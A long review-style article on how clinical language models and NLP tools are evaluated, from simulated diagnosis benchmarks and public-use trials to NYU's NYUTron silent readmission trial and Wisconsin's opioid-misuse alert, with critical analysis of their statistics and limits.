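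The system's F1 was 0.937 at Mayo. The first version at Sanford scored 0.813, and adapting it to the local notes raised the score to 0.908. *Natural Language Processing for Asthma Ascertainment in Different Practice Settings* (2018) reports how the adapted system did on 297 other Sanford children. It identified 74 as having asthma and a human reviewer identified 72, with 66 in common. That gives a PPV of 89% and a sensitivity of 92%.

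These are good results for a system at its second site, but they required a lot of local work. People had to review the charts of 298 Sanford children to adapt the system and another 297 to test it. An asthma system may also be fairly easy to transfer, because it looks for predetermined criteria that mean the same thing in both hospitals.

Other conditions depend more on how a hospital lays out its notes. *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions* looked at how staff record whether patients can manage daily activities such as washing and dressing. Two of the institutions relied heavily on standard questionnaires, though in different ways, and a third did not use them for this purpose, so rules that search for a questionnaire's name would find nothing there. Even finding the right notes can be difficult. *Evaluation of the portability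 of computable phenotypes with natural language processing*, which covers a network of American research sites, found that hospitals differ in how they name and structure their documents. Still, adding text analysis generally improved the network's methods for identifying patients, at both new and original sites.

LLMs should handle unfamiliar wording better, because their training data includes far more of it, but there is still little evidence from actual notes. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, from October 2026, tested an LLM agent that pieces together the history of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. The researchers then ran it unchanged on 20 patients from MIMIC-IV. The methods being compared ranked in the same order as before, but with so few patients, their confidence intervals all overlapped.

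The researchers state that this was not external validation. They selected the MIMIC patients from intensive care admissions by diagnosis code, and these patients had a median of 29 documents each, compared with 50.5 in the original group. MIMIC is a convenient source of data from a second hospital, but its patients often don't fit the research question.

Privacy rules also kept the strongest models out of that comparison, because the hospital could not send its records to outside companies. Similarly, *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested open models on notes from MIMIC-IV and the University of Minnesota, but tested commercial models such as GPT-4o on published case reports. As a result, researchers have often tested the strongest models on text that is less realistic than hospital notes.

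### From exam questions to simulated patients

Medical licensing exams are easy to give to a commercial model because they contain no private data. But they supply all the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) built a more realistic test from the MIMIC records of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflammation in the colon).

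In one version, the model received all the information at once. In the other, it started with the patient's account of the illness and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans, and the software returned the real findings. MIMIC's rules at the time barred researchers from sending the data to outside companies, so Hager and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 and models derived from it.

| Model | Correct diagnosis, all information supplied | Correct diagnosis, model requests information |
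|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Every model did worse when it had to gather the facts itself. On a subset of 80 patients, with all the information supplied, German hospital doctors still in training averaged 87.5% and a more senior American doctor reached 92.5%. The models also had trouble with simple tasks, often failing to tell whether a laboratory result was low, normal or high even when given the normal range.

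Those scores are now out of date. Hager's group in Munich, including Schwethelm, has since tested newer models on the same four conditions with all the information supplied, and the larger ones diagnosed 87% to 90% of cases correctly. The group also built a harder test with 10,000 cases and 19 conditions, in which the model must request specific items, such as an abdominal examination or a troponin test for heart damage. The larger models diagnosed 82% to 88% of these cases correctly.

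The new test also guards better against leakage. Its data separate examinations at admission from those at discharge, so the researchers could exclude findings that doctors made only after the diagnosis. But it still relies on decisions that the hospital's doctors made. If a model orders a test that they did not, the software replies that the lab cannot perform it, so the model gets no credit for thinking of a useful test that the doctors missed. An available result can also be a hint, because it means that a doctor thought the test worth ordering. The researchers also selected admissions with enough recorded evidence to reach a diagnosis, which doctors do not always have in practice.

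### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

The most impressive simulated result so far comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, discuss them and agree on a final answer. Microsoft published its study in *Science* in October 2026. The system and human physicians worked through 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, asking questions and ordering tests as they went.

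MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On a set of more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%. The second result matters more for everyday care because few patients have illnesses unusual enough to be published in a medical journal.

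The size of the lead depends partly on which resources the physicians could use. In an earlier version of the study, they had no access to search engines, textbooks or colleagues. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that 21 doctors solved 19.9% of the cases under these rules, while MAI-DxO solved 85%. Park Jeong-min (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, gives the physicians' score in the *Science* study as 22% without references, so access to references raised their score by about 14 percentage points. Park also relays a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals would normally send such difficult cases to specialists or a team. Specialists might narrow the gap, but the study did not include them.

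MAI-DxO clearly outperformed the physicians on Microsoft's task. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital where the MIMIC records come from. Park says the study has already begun, while EconoTimes describes it as planned.

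### What happened when people used the models

In a simulated case, the model receives accurate answers to its questions, and its final diagnosis counts as the result. Neither is guaranteed when members of the public ask a chatbot about their symptoms. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this at the University of Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK.

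Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They named the conditions they thought relevant and chose a course of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, often the NHS site.

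The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with an LLM playing the part of the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one.

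Some information never reached the model. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some of the model's advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

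The models mentioned at least one relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many participants left it out of their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, and about a third of these were correct. Participants were not very good at identifying the correct ones.

Performance on exam questions did little to predict this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a widely used set of licensing-exam questions, covering the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the corresponding scenario right. The simulated patients' success at naming conditions in a given scenario was also unrelated to that of real people.

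The trial has limits. Its participants were not ill, and someone with a terrifying headache might describe it more fully or follow advice more readily. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. A newer model might ask better questions and make its main recommendation harder to miss. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit.

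### What a benchmark assumes

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) argues that such gaps come from unstated assumptions about how people will use a model. It divides these into task assumptions and outcome assumptions. Task assumptions concern the conversation, for example that a user will describe every symptom in one clear message. Researchers can test them by collecting real conversations, and then improve the benchmark. Outcome assumptions concern what happens afterwards, for example that the user will follow the advice. No benchmark can test those, however well designed, because they depend on what people do after the conversation.

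They write the gap between a model's performance in use, R_D, and its benchmark score, R_B, as a sum over the assumptions:

R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a

Each Γ_a is the change in performance when assumption a no longer holds. Raman and colleagues estimated these changes for the Oxford trial, starting from the models' 95% success at naming a relevant condition.

| Change in the conditions | Success rate | Drop, in percentage points |
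|---|---|---|
| Doctors' complete descriptions | 95% | – |
| Descriptions in users' own words, single message | 83% | 12 |
| Back-and-forth conversation | 64% | 19 |
| The user gives the final answer | 34% | 30 |

On this estimate, better benchmarks could have revealed about half of the gap, 31 of the 61 points. The rest appeared only once people made the decision. The split is approximate, because making the changes in a different order would alter the individual drops, and the last figure is whatever the first two steps left unexplained. Raman and colleagues present the split as an illustration from one study.

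They also interpret use in practice too broadly. They describe the Oxford trial as having real patients, although its participants were paid volunteers acting out scenarios, and they count Hager's test on MIMIC records as "deployment performance". Neither was live deployment, since no patient's care depended on the output. The gap between benchmark performance and performance in actual care could be larger or smaller than these studies suggest.

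Defenders of benchmarks often argue that they have driven much of the progress in machine learning, and that medicine has no obvious reason to give them up. Raman and colleagues agree that benchmarks are a necessary first step, but argue that nobody can test a patient's behaviour, as programmers can test code, in a safe environment that closely resembles real use. They propose that developers publish each benchmark's assumptions and then test the important ones in stages.

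Benchmarks work well for filtering out bad models. Hager and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of low laboratory results as low, even when given the normal range. A hospital could reject that model for diagnosis without running a trial. Such checks are also cheap. Schwethelm and colleagues spent €1,894.61 on processing fees to turn 300,720 discharge summaries into structured data, which is less than one cent each.

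Choosing between models that pass is harder. When Bean and colleagues tested the models alone, Llama 3 was the best at naming a relevant condition and Command R+ was the worst. In conversations with people, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often (73.2%, compared with 67.0% for Llama 3 and 65.7% for GPT-4o). These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they give a buyer little reason to trust the original ranking.

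Testing with people need not be very expensive either. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298. That excludes the doctors' and researchers' time, and a trial with real patients would cost far more. Still, a developer with the money to build a medical chatbot can afford to watch a thousand people use it before releasing it to the public.

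## NYUTron: a readmission model run silently on live admissions

NYUTron is one of the few published clinical NLP models that researchers have run on live hospital records. It reads a doctor's discharge note and estimates the chance that the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, built it with the chip company NVIDIA. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes its training, its tests on stored notes and a four-month trial on patients being discharged. In the trial, the model predicted readmission almost as well as it had on stored notes. The trial did not test whether the predictions help patients, and NYU does not appear to have published one that does.

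### Training on the hospitals' own notes

The team trained NYUTron in two steps. The first, pretraining, used 7.25 million notes that staff at four NYU hospitals had written about 387,144 patients between 2011 and 2020. Software hid about 15% of the words and word fragments in these notes, and the model learned to predict them. This method needed no labels, and the model could learn the hospitals' own vocabulary and abbreviations. Pretraining took three weeks on 24 NVIDIA processors.

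The second step, fine-tuning, trained the model to make a particular prediction. For readmission, the team took 506,740 discharge notes and checked whether each patient had another admission note within 30 days. It used most of these notes for training and kept the rest for testing. The team checked NYU's own records, so a patient readmitted to a different hospital would probably count as not readmitted.

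NYUTron returns only a probability and cannot write text or follow instructions, though Jiang and colleagues call it a large language model. It has 109 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training), which is tiny by current standards. It can process no more than 512 words or word fragments at a time. The discharge notes averaged about 960 words, so the model could process at most roughly the first half of a typical note.

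The team fine-tuned separate versions for five tasks and compared most of them with conventional models that use coded data, such as age and heart rate.

| Prediction | Made at | AUROC | Reported gain over coded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to hospital within 30 days | Discharge | 0.799 | 5.4% |
| Death in hospital | Admission | 0.949 | 7.4% |
| Burden of chronic illness | Admission | 0.894 | – |
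| Length of stay, in four ranges | Admission | 0.787 | 12.3% |
| Insurer's initial refusal to pay | Admission | 0.872 | 14.7% |

NYUTron's 79% for length of stay is an AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients. *NYUTron Designed to Smooth Hospital Operations for Better Patient Care*, NYU Langone Health's press release for the study, says the model "estimated 79 percent of patients' actual length of stay", which is easy to misread as meaning that 79% of the estimates were right.

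### Readmission on stored notes

The conventional readmission model, LACE, used four facts: length of stay, whether the admission was an emergency, other illnesses, and recent emergency visits. NYUTron did better than LACE only when it was fine-tuned on plenty of local data. With 100 or 1,000 labelled notes, the two performed about equally, and NYUTron needed around 10,000 to reach an AUROC of 0.75. A small hospital might therefore gain little by using NYUTron instead of LACE.

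Pretraining on NYU's own notes gave NYUTron no advantage over a model pretrained partly on University of Florida notes, once the team had fine-tuned both on all of NYU's readmission data (0.799 for NYUTron, 0.801 for the other model). Local fine-tuning did help. Models fine-tuned in Manhattan did worse in Brooklyn than models fine-tuned in Brooklyn, and the reverse was also true, although both hospitals belong to NYU.

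The team also gave six physicians 20 discharge summaries and asked which patients had been readmitted. NYUTron identified nine of the eleven who had been, and the median physician identified half, with the same rate of false alarms. Five of the physicians were neurosurgeons or neurosurgery trainees, and the sixth was an intensive care trainee. All were judging patients they didn't know from the summaries alone. A general physician who had treated the patients might have done better. In Healthcare Innovation's *Q&A*, the study's senior author, Eric Oermann, said the model did not outperform one very senior physician.

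### Four months of live discharges

The live trial ran from January to April 2022. Epic, the hospitals' EHR software, sent each discharge summary to a separate NYU server when a doctor signed it. The server ran the model and stored the prediction in a database.

Over the four months there were 29,286 discharges, and 3,271 patients (11.17%) returned within 30 days. NYUTron had flagged 2,692 of those, which is a recall of 82.3%. Its precision was 20.58%. The number of flags follows from these figures:

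2,692 / 0.2058 ≈ 13,080 flags, or about 45 per 100 discharges

Of those 45 flagged patients, about 9 were readmitted and 36 were not. Another 2 were readmitted without being flagged. Across the hospitals, that rate works out to about 109 flags a day.

The model does separate patients by risk. About 21% of flagged patients returned, compared with 3.6% of the others. But it flagged almost half of all patients, so doctors would have trouble treating a flag as a warning.

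The number is so high because the team set the threshold at 0.07 to get recall above 80%. The model therefore flagged any patient it gave at least a 7% chance of readmission, even though the average patient had an 11% chance.

The model's AUROC was 0.841 on stored notes from the same years as the training data, 0.802 on stored notes from the second half of 2021, and 0.787 in the live trial. Most of the drop appeared before the live trial, so testing this model on later stored notes gave a good estimate of its live performance.

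It isn't clear how silent the trial was. Jiang and colleagues call it non-interventional, but they also write that the server "generates an email to the signing physician" and don't say whether it did so during those four months. If it did, the trial would count as live deployment, and some doctors may have acted on the predictions. Any readmissions they prevented would have made the model look less precise than it was.

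### The physicians' review

Correctly predicting a readmission is useful only if someone could have prevented the readmission. To estimate how often this was possible, physicians reviewed 100 readmissions that NYUTron had correctly predicted.

| Physicians' judgement | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The return was unplanned | 61 |
| It would have incurred a penalty under Medicare rules | 50 |
| Better care at discharge could have prevented it | 27 |

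If 27% of all correctly predicted readmissions were preventable, a hospital would have to follow up about 18 flagged patients to reach one with a preventable readmission. The follow-up might still fail to prevent it.

The 27% is a rough figure, however. The main text describes the 100 cases as randomly sampled, but according to the methods section, the team took 20 cases from each of the five largest departments, the ten with the highest predicted probabilities and the ten with the lowest. The reviewers also knew that every patient had come back, which can make a problem look more preventable than it seemed at the time. They did not review the returns that NYUTron missed, so the model may be no better at finding preventable returns than at finding others.

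In the reviewed cases, the model gave planned returns an average readmission probability of 82%, against 32% for unplanned ones. Doctors often mention a planned return in the discharge note, for instance when a patient is due back for more chemotherapy, and the model may have picked this up. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of flags, but many of the remaining ones would probably be for patients the hospital already expected back. The team could have avoided this by training the model only on unplanned returns.

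### Why the trial could not show a benefit

The trial put all patients in one group, so there was no comparison for its 11.17% readmission rate. It also included no treatment or follow-up that might have lowered the rate. For NYUTron to lower it, doctors would have to read the model's predictions and have something effective to offer patients.

They would also need time. The model runs when a doctor signs the discharge summary, usually close to when the patient leaves. That is early enough to arrange a phone call or clinic visit but probably too late to change treatment in hospital. Running the model a day earlier would give doctors more time, but the summary might not exist yet.

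In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy from its effect on patients. A model can stay accurate but stop helping patients, for example because staff no longer act on its alerts. They also argue that conventional randomised trials are badly suited to AI, since a trial can take years and the model may be out of date by the end. They prefer trials that can adapt as the model and the hospital change.

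Trial speed is less of a problem for readmission, because the outcome is known after 30 days and large hospital systems discharge thousands of patients a month. Suppose a programme of phone calls cut readmissions among flagged patients by a tenth, from 20.6% to 18.5%. A trial would need roughly 5,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. NYUTron produced more than enough flags for this in four months. Recruitment would take longer in practice, because some patients would decline and others would be flagged more than once, but it wouldn't have to take years.

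Jiang and colleagues agree that the "ultimate validation" must come from randomised trials of interventions based on the predictions. They also warn that doctors and administrators might rely on the model too much.

### How to run a silent trial

A silent trial starts with a fixed model and a fixed threshold, as NYU's did. If the team could change either after seeing the outcomes, it could pick whichever version happened to look best.

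The threshold needs its own check. Kwong and colleagues tested a kidney-scan model in Toronto with the threshold set to detect 90% of blocked kidneys. In the silent trial, the model flagged every kidney, blocked or not. After the team corrected the file format, the model still flagged 68% of the kidneys that were not blocked at the same threshold.

The data should reach the model by the same route and at the same moment as in real use. An overnight export of finished records is unsuitable because it may include text that staff added later. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends also recording delays, missing data and how often the model is used on a kind of patient it was not built for.

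In Toronto, a separate research team recorded the predictions to keep them hidden from the clinical team, which treated patients as usual. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* says the output should stay out of the medical record, where a clinician might see it. It also says that in the United States, an ethics board must determine whether the software is a medical device.

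The team then waits for the outcomes, which for readmission are known 30 days after the last discharge. Collecting plenty of data at this stage is worthwhile, because outcomes are harder to interpret once doctors start acting on the predictions. Fosset and colleagues describe how a model retrained on data from that later period can learn to rate high-risk patients as safe, because its earlier alerts led to treatment that helped them do well.

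An overall result can hide a group of patients for whom the model works badly, so the team should also compare results by subgroup. NYUTron's performance varied by department, by patient demographics and from month to month, and Jiang and colleagues left the causes to future work. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues at NYU, 2024) examines part of this question by comparing a readmission model's performance across four hospitals and by insurance, race, age and other illnesses.

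Subgroups can be too small for reliable estimates. Kwong and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% for girls, but that figure is based on only six blocked kidneys, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

Before seeing any results, the hospital should decide which ones would justify moving beyond the silent run. For a readmission model, it might require a recall of at least 70% at every site and no more flags than its nurses can follow up. If the nurses can phone 15 patients per 100 discharges, a threshold that flags 45 doesn't meet the second requirement, even if the model's AUROC is high.

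A model that fails a silent trial can be retrained and tested again, but the new test needs new patients. The Toronto team retrained its model with data from the first silent trial and tested it on 202 later patients, with an AUROC of 0.91. Testing the retrained model only on the first group would have shown little, because the team had used those patients to find the fault.

### What published silent trials measure

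Published silent trials often leave out much of this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) searched three databases for silent trials of any kind of medical AI from 2015 to 2025. It identified 891 articles, of which 75 qualified.

Nearly all the papers reported technical measures such as AUROC, precision and recall. Far fewer reported checking the model's output against the findings of clinicians on site, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The papers also included relatively little about how people would use the model or whether anyone had consulted staff and patients. Researchers also had different reasons for running the trials.

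Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, said in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures that "weren't clinically useful", and that others did the bare minimum without describing how the model performed in a clinical setting.

NYU's trial was better than that in one respect, because physicians judged whether the predicted returns were preventable. But Jiang and colleagues give no figures on whether doctors would read the emails or how they would respond. Researchers can ask doctors, or show them examples, without revealing any live predictions. Kwong and colleagues involved clinicians and patient representatives in designing their software and gave families a questionnaire. They found that patients did not understand how the model would be used in their care.

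The review is part of Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration that is writing guidance for silent trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, introduced the project and argued that hospitals could use these trials not only to measure accuracy but also for many other purposes, such as choosing thresholds, testing the workflow and checking fairness locally. Health AI Partnership's *The CANAIRI in the coal mine* describes plans for a toolkit and a Delphi study, in which experts answer several rounds of questions to reach agreement. Melissa McCradden, who leads the project, would like hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before adopting an AI tool. This would catch failures like the one in Toronto, but a hospital could meet the requirement without knowing whether the tool helps anyone.

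### What NYU has published since

NYU began using NYUTron before any outcome trial. The June 2023 press release described the model as "currently in use" in its hospitals. Costa's *NYU, NVIDIA Collaborate on Large Language Model to Predict Patient Readmission* reported at the same time that the model had processed more than 50,000 discharges and that doctors received its predictions by email. At the rate seen in the silent trial, it would have flagged about 22,000 of those discharges.

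Costa also wrote that Oermann's team was planning a clinical trial to test whether interventions based on the predictions reduce readmissions. Oermann confirmed this to Healthcare Innovation and said the team was developing more than 100 other tasks. More than three years later, no results from such a trial appear to have been published.

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Lang1, NYU's successor to NYUTron. Its developers trained it on 180 million clinical notes from 11.7 million patients, along with a large amount of internet text. A single version can handle all five of NYUTron's tasks. The researchers tested it on stored notes from 2024, newer than any of its training data.

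| Model | Fine-tuned on NYU's tasks? | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Lang1, 1 billion parameters | Yes | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama, 70 billion | Yes | 0.805 |
| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion | No | 0.725 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.595 |

The comparison with the last two models is realistic for a hospital that buys access to a general model and uses it without fine-tuning it. Both models are now old, and a current one might do better. Fine-tuning explains much of the gap, since Lang1 itself was close to chance on these tasks before it was fine-tuned. Training the 1-billion-parameter version cost about $180,000, which a large hospital system could afford.

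Lang1 was only slightly more accurate than NYUTron on average, and its paper reports no live test. The paper also says NYUTron "established the clinical utility" of such predictions, citing the 2022 deployment and the comparisons with older models. That evidence shows that NYUTron can predict, but not that it is useful in patient care, which the planned trial was supposed to test.

NYU has run a randomised trial of a different text tool. NYU Langone Health's trial registration, *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries*, describes randomly assigning patients to receive either standard discharge instructions or additional AI-written ones in plainer language. The trial, which the registry lists as completed, concerned how well patients understood their discharge summaries and did not measure NYUTron's effect on readmissions. It does show that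 NYU could randomise patients at discharge, when NYUTron also makes its predictions.

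## The Wisconsin opioid screener: from research model to hospital alert

SMART-AI, a model that reads hospital notes for signs of opioid misuse, has gone further than NYUTron. At the University of Wisconsin's hospital in Madison, its output reached the doctors treating the patients, as an alert advising them to call in the hospital's addiction specialists. The hospital switched it on for adult inpatients in March 2023, and researchers compared the next eight months with the same months in the two previous years. Slightly more patients saw a specialist, and fewer of those patients came back to the hospital within 30 days. The alert could explain the increase in specialist visits, but probably not most of the drop in readmissions.

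| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| October 2017 to December 2019 | Chicago hospital notes used for training |
| January to December 2020 | Later notes from the same hospital used for testing |
| October 2020 | Wisconsin begins connecting the model to its record software |
| 2022 | Validation study published |
| December 2022 to February 2023 | Adjustments to the alert |
| March to October 2023 | Hospital-wide use and evaluation |
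| 2025 | Results published in *Nature Medicine* |

### Learning from a screening programme in Chicago

The Chicago notes came from Rush University Medical Center, which had started asking all its inpatients about alcohol and drugs in 2017. Anyone who reported drug use was supposed to answer a longer questionnaire, the Drug Abuse Screening Test. The developers used the answers, rather than diagnosis codes, to label each patient. They trained the model to predict these labels from the notes that staff wrote in the patient's first 24 hours in the hospital. The first 24 hours provided enough text and left time for a specialist to visit before the patient went home.

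Afshar, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm*, tested the model on 16,917 patients for alcohol, opioid and other drug misuse. It worked best for opioid misuse. Joyce, Markossian and colleagues (2022), in *The Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support Tool Using Natural Language Processing*, reported that finding one true case would take about 1.3 alerts for opioids, compared with 2.6 for drugs such as cocaine. The opioid results were similar at a second, independent health system.

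The developers set the threshold at a probability of 0.05. In the validation data, this gave a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 99% and a positive predictive value of 76%, with 26 alerts per 1,000 inpatients. Wisconsin's addiction specialists agreed they could handle that many referrals.

### From a note to an alert

*Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* (Afshar, Adelaine and colleagues, 2023) describes how Wisconsin connected the model to its record software, Epic.

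1. A nurse or doctor files a note in Epic. Another program sends a copy, in a standard format for health data, to the hospital's secure storage on Microsoft's cloud.
2. Every 15 minutes, a script passes the new notes to cTAKES, a free program that finds medical terms and converts them to codes from a national vocabulary. "Heroin misuse" becomes C0600241, and "history of heroin misuse" becomes C3266350.
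3. A neural network reads the codes from all the patient's notes so far and calculates a probability of opioid misuse. It recognises 37,317 different codes.
4. When a clinician opens the patient's chart, Epic requests the latest score. If the score is above 0.05, an alert appears.
5. The alert recommends an addiction consultation and preselects a standard checklist for opioid withdrawal. The clinician can order both or dismiss the alert.

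The alert is ready within minutes of the note. Using codes also made the model easier to share, since developers can publish it without any patient's text. But codes lose some of the note's meaning. The team left cTAKES's negation detection module off, so "heroin use" and "denies heroin use" could produce the same code. The network may have learned to compensate by using the other codes in the note, but the team did not report testing this.

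An emergency department note from the study shows what can trigger an alert. A man had come in with abdominal pain, nausea and shortness of breath, and his history listed asthma, two old fractures, bowel disease and a past heroin overdose. The model gave him a score of 0.675. For comparison, the researchers ran an artificial note made of generic codes, which scored 0.069. That is also above the stated threshold of 0.05, although results from an artificial note may not apply to real ones.

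### The work before launch

Building the connection took 28 months, from October 2020 to January 2023. Six specialists worked on it part-time, for a total of about 18 person-months. More than half of that was machine-learning engineering, and the rest was data science and analytics. The neural network already existed, so this work covered only sending one hospital's notes to it and getting its scores back.

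The longest delay, six months, came from setting up acceptable security checks for patient data that had to pass between Microsoft's cloud and Epic's. Committees for inpatient care, nursing documentation, decision support and AI also had to approve the project.

The accuracy check in Wisconsin was much smaller. A physician reviewed 100 hospital stays from 2021, and the model had 93% sensitivity and 92% specificity. The team called this silent testing but used stored records, whereas NYU ran its model on live discharges. The sample probably included only about 14 true cases, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 66% to 99%. The team also deliberately included extra patients with substance-use codes, so the sample is a poor guide to the number of false alerts across a whole hospital.

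After interviewing five clinicians about the alert, the team gave clinicians more ways to refuse its advice. In the final adjustments before launch, the team built the withdrawal checklist into the alert and added emergency department notes so that the alert could appear earlier. All six clinicians who answered a survey called the alert helpful and said it did not disrupt their work, but six people are too few to represent a hospital.

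### Eight months of alerts

The preprint *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the study, which covered 51,760 adult hospitalisations.

| | March–October 2021 and 2022 | March–October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisations (approximate) | 34,100 | 17,700 |
| Hospitalisations with an addiction consultation | 460 (1.35%) | 267 (1.51%) |
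| Patients given medication for opioid use disorder | 0.76% | 0.71% |
| Median time until the consultation order | 8.4 hours | 11.7 hours |
| 30-day readmission after a consultation | 13.7% | 7.9% |
| 30-day readmission, all inpatients | 13.9% | 14.0% |

During the eight months with the model, 4,328 alerts appeared for only 157 hospitalisations. The alert came back whenever someone opened the chart until a clinician acted on it, so the typical flagged patient had ten alerts. Clinicians dismissed 3,789 of the alerts without giving a reason.

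Doctors used the alert to order consultations for 34 (22%) of the 157 flagged hospitalisations, or about one a week. Less than 1% of the alerts led to a consultation order. Doctors requested the other 233 consultations that year in the usual way, on their own initiative.

Afshar and colleagues note that most of the recorded reasons for dismissal were unrelated to the model's accuracy. But clinicians gave a reason for only a few hundred dismissals, so nobody knows why they dismissed the rest. Some may have thought the model was wrong, while others may have been consultants or night staff who left the decision to the patient's main team.

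The model also flagged far fewer patients than the validation study predicted, about 9 per 1,000 hospitalisations instead of 26. Madison may have fewer inpatients with opioid problems than Chicago, and the hospital had excluded some groups from the alert. The model may also have missed more cases in Wisconsin's notes. The preprint does not report sensitivity during live use, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

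### What "non-inferior" means here

The study's main conclusion is that consultation rates with the model were non-inferior to those without it, meaning they were not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case half a percentage point. Researchers often use a non-inferiority test when a new method is cheaper or easier than the old one and only has to do about as well.

The team chose that margin by assuming that about 3% of inpatients would have an opioid problem, so the limit was a fall to 2.5%. But the consultation rate before the model was only 1.35%. A drop of half a percentage point would have taken it to 0.85%, so the hospital could have lost more than a third of its consultations without crossing the margin.

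The test was also easy to pass because doctors could still request consultations as they had before the alert. If they had all ignored the alert and kept requesting consultations at the usual rate, the result would still have been "non-inferior". The 233 consultations ordered without the alert were 1.32% of hospitalisations, almost the same as the earlier rate.

Whether the alert added any consultations is a more useful question. The rate rose by 0.16 percentage points, or about 28 consultations, which is close to the 34 that doctors ordered through the alert. That fits a small real benefit. But after adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds ratio was 1.09 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.28, which also fits no change at all. (An odds ratio of 1 means that the odds were the same in both periods.)

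The original plan included a better comparison. The 2023 pipeline paper proposed running the model on old notes to find patients it would have flagged before launch, then comparing their care with that of patients it flagged afterward. This would have shown whether the alert changed care for the patients it was meant to help. The main published result instead counts consultations among all adult inpatients, nearly all of whom the model never flagged.

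### Who went back to hospital

The readmission result attracted more attention. Among patients who had a consultation, 63 of 460 were readmitted within 30 days in the earlier periods, compared with 21 of 267 in 2023. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.91). Afshar and colleagues estimate that this amounts to 15.6 fewer readmissions.

This analysis compared everyone who had a consultation in 2023 with everyone who had one earlier, and doctors had referred most of the 2023 group without using the alert. UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* incorrectly describes it as a comparison between patients the AI identified and patients doctors referred.

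This makes it hard to credit the alert with the whole reduction. At the earlier readmission rate, about five of the 34 patients referred through the alert would have been readmitted. Even if the alert had prevented all five, that would explain less than a third of the reduction of 15.6 readmissions.

The researchers suggest that repeated alerts reminded doctors of a patient's addiction and the help available. This could also have affected patients whose consultations did not come through the alert. But alerts appeared in only 157 hospitalisations, so at least 110 of the 267 consultations in 2023 were for patients who never triggered one.

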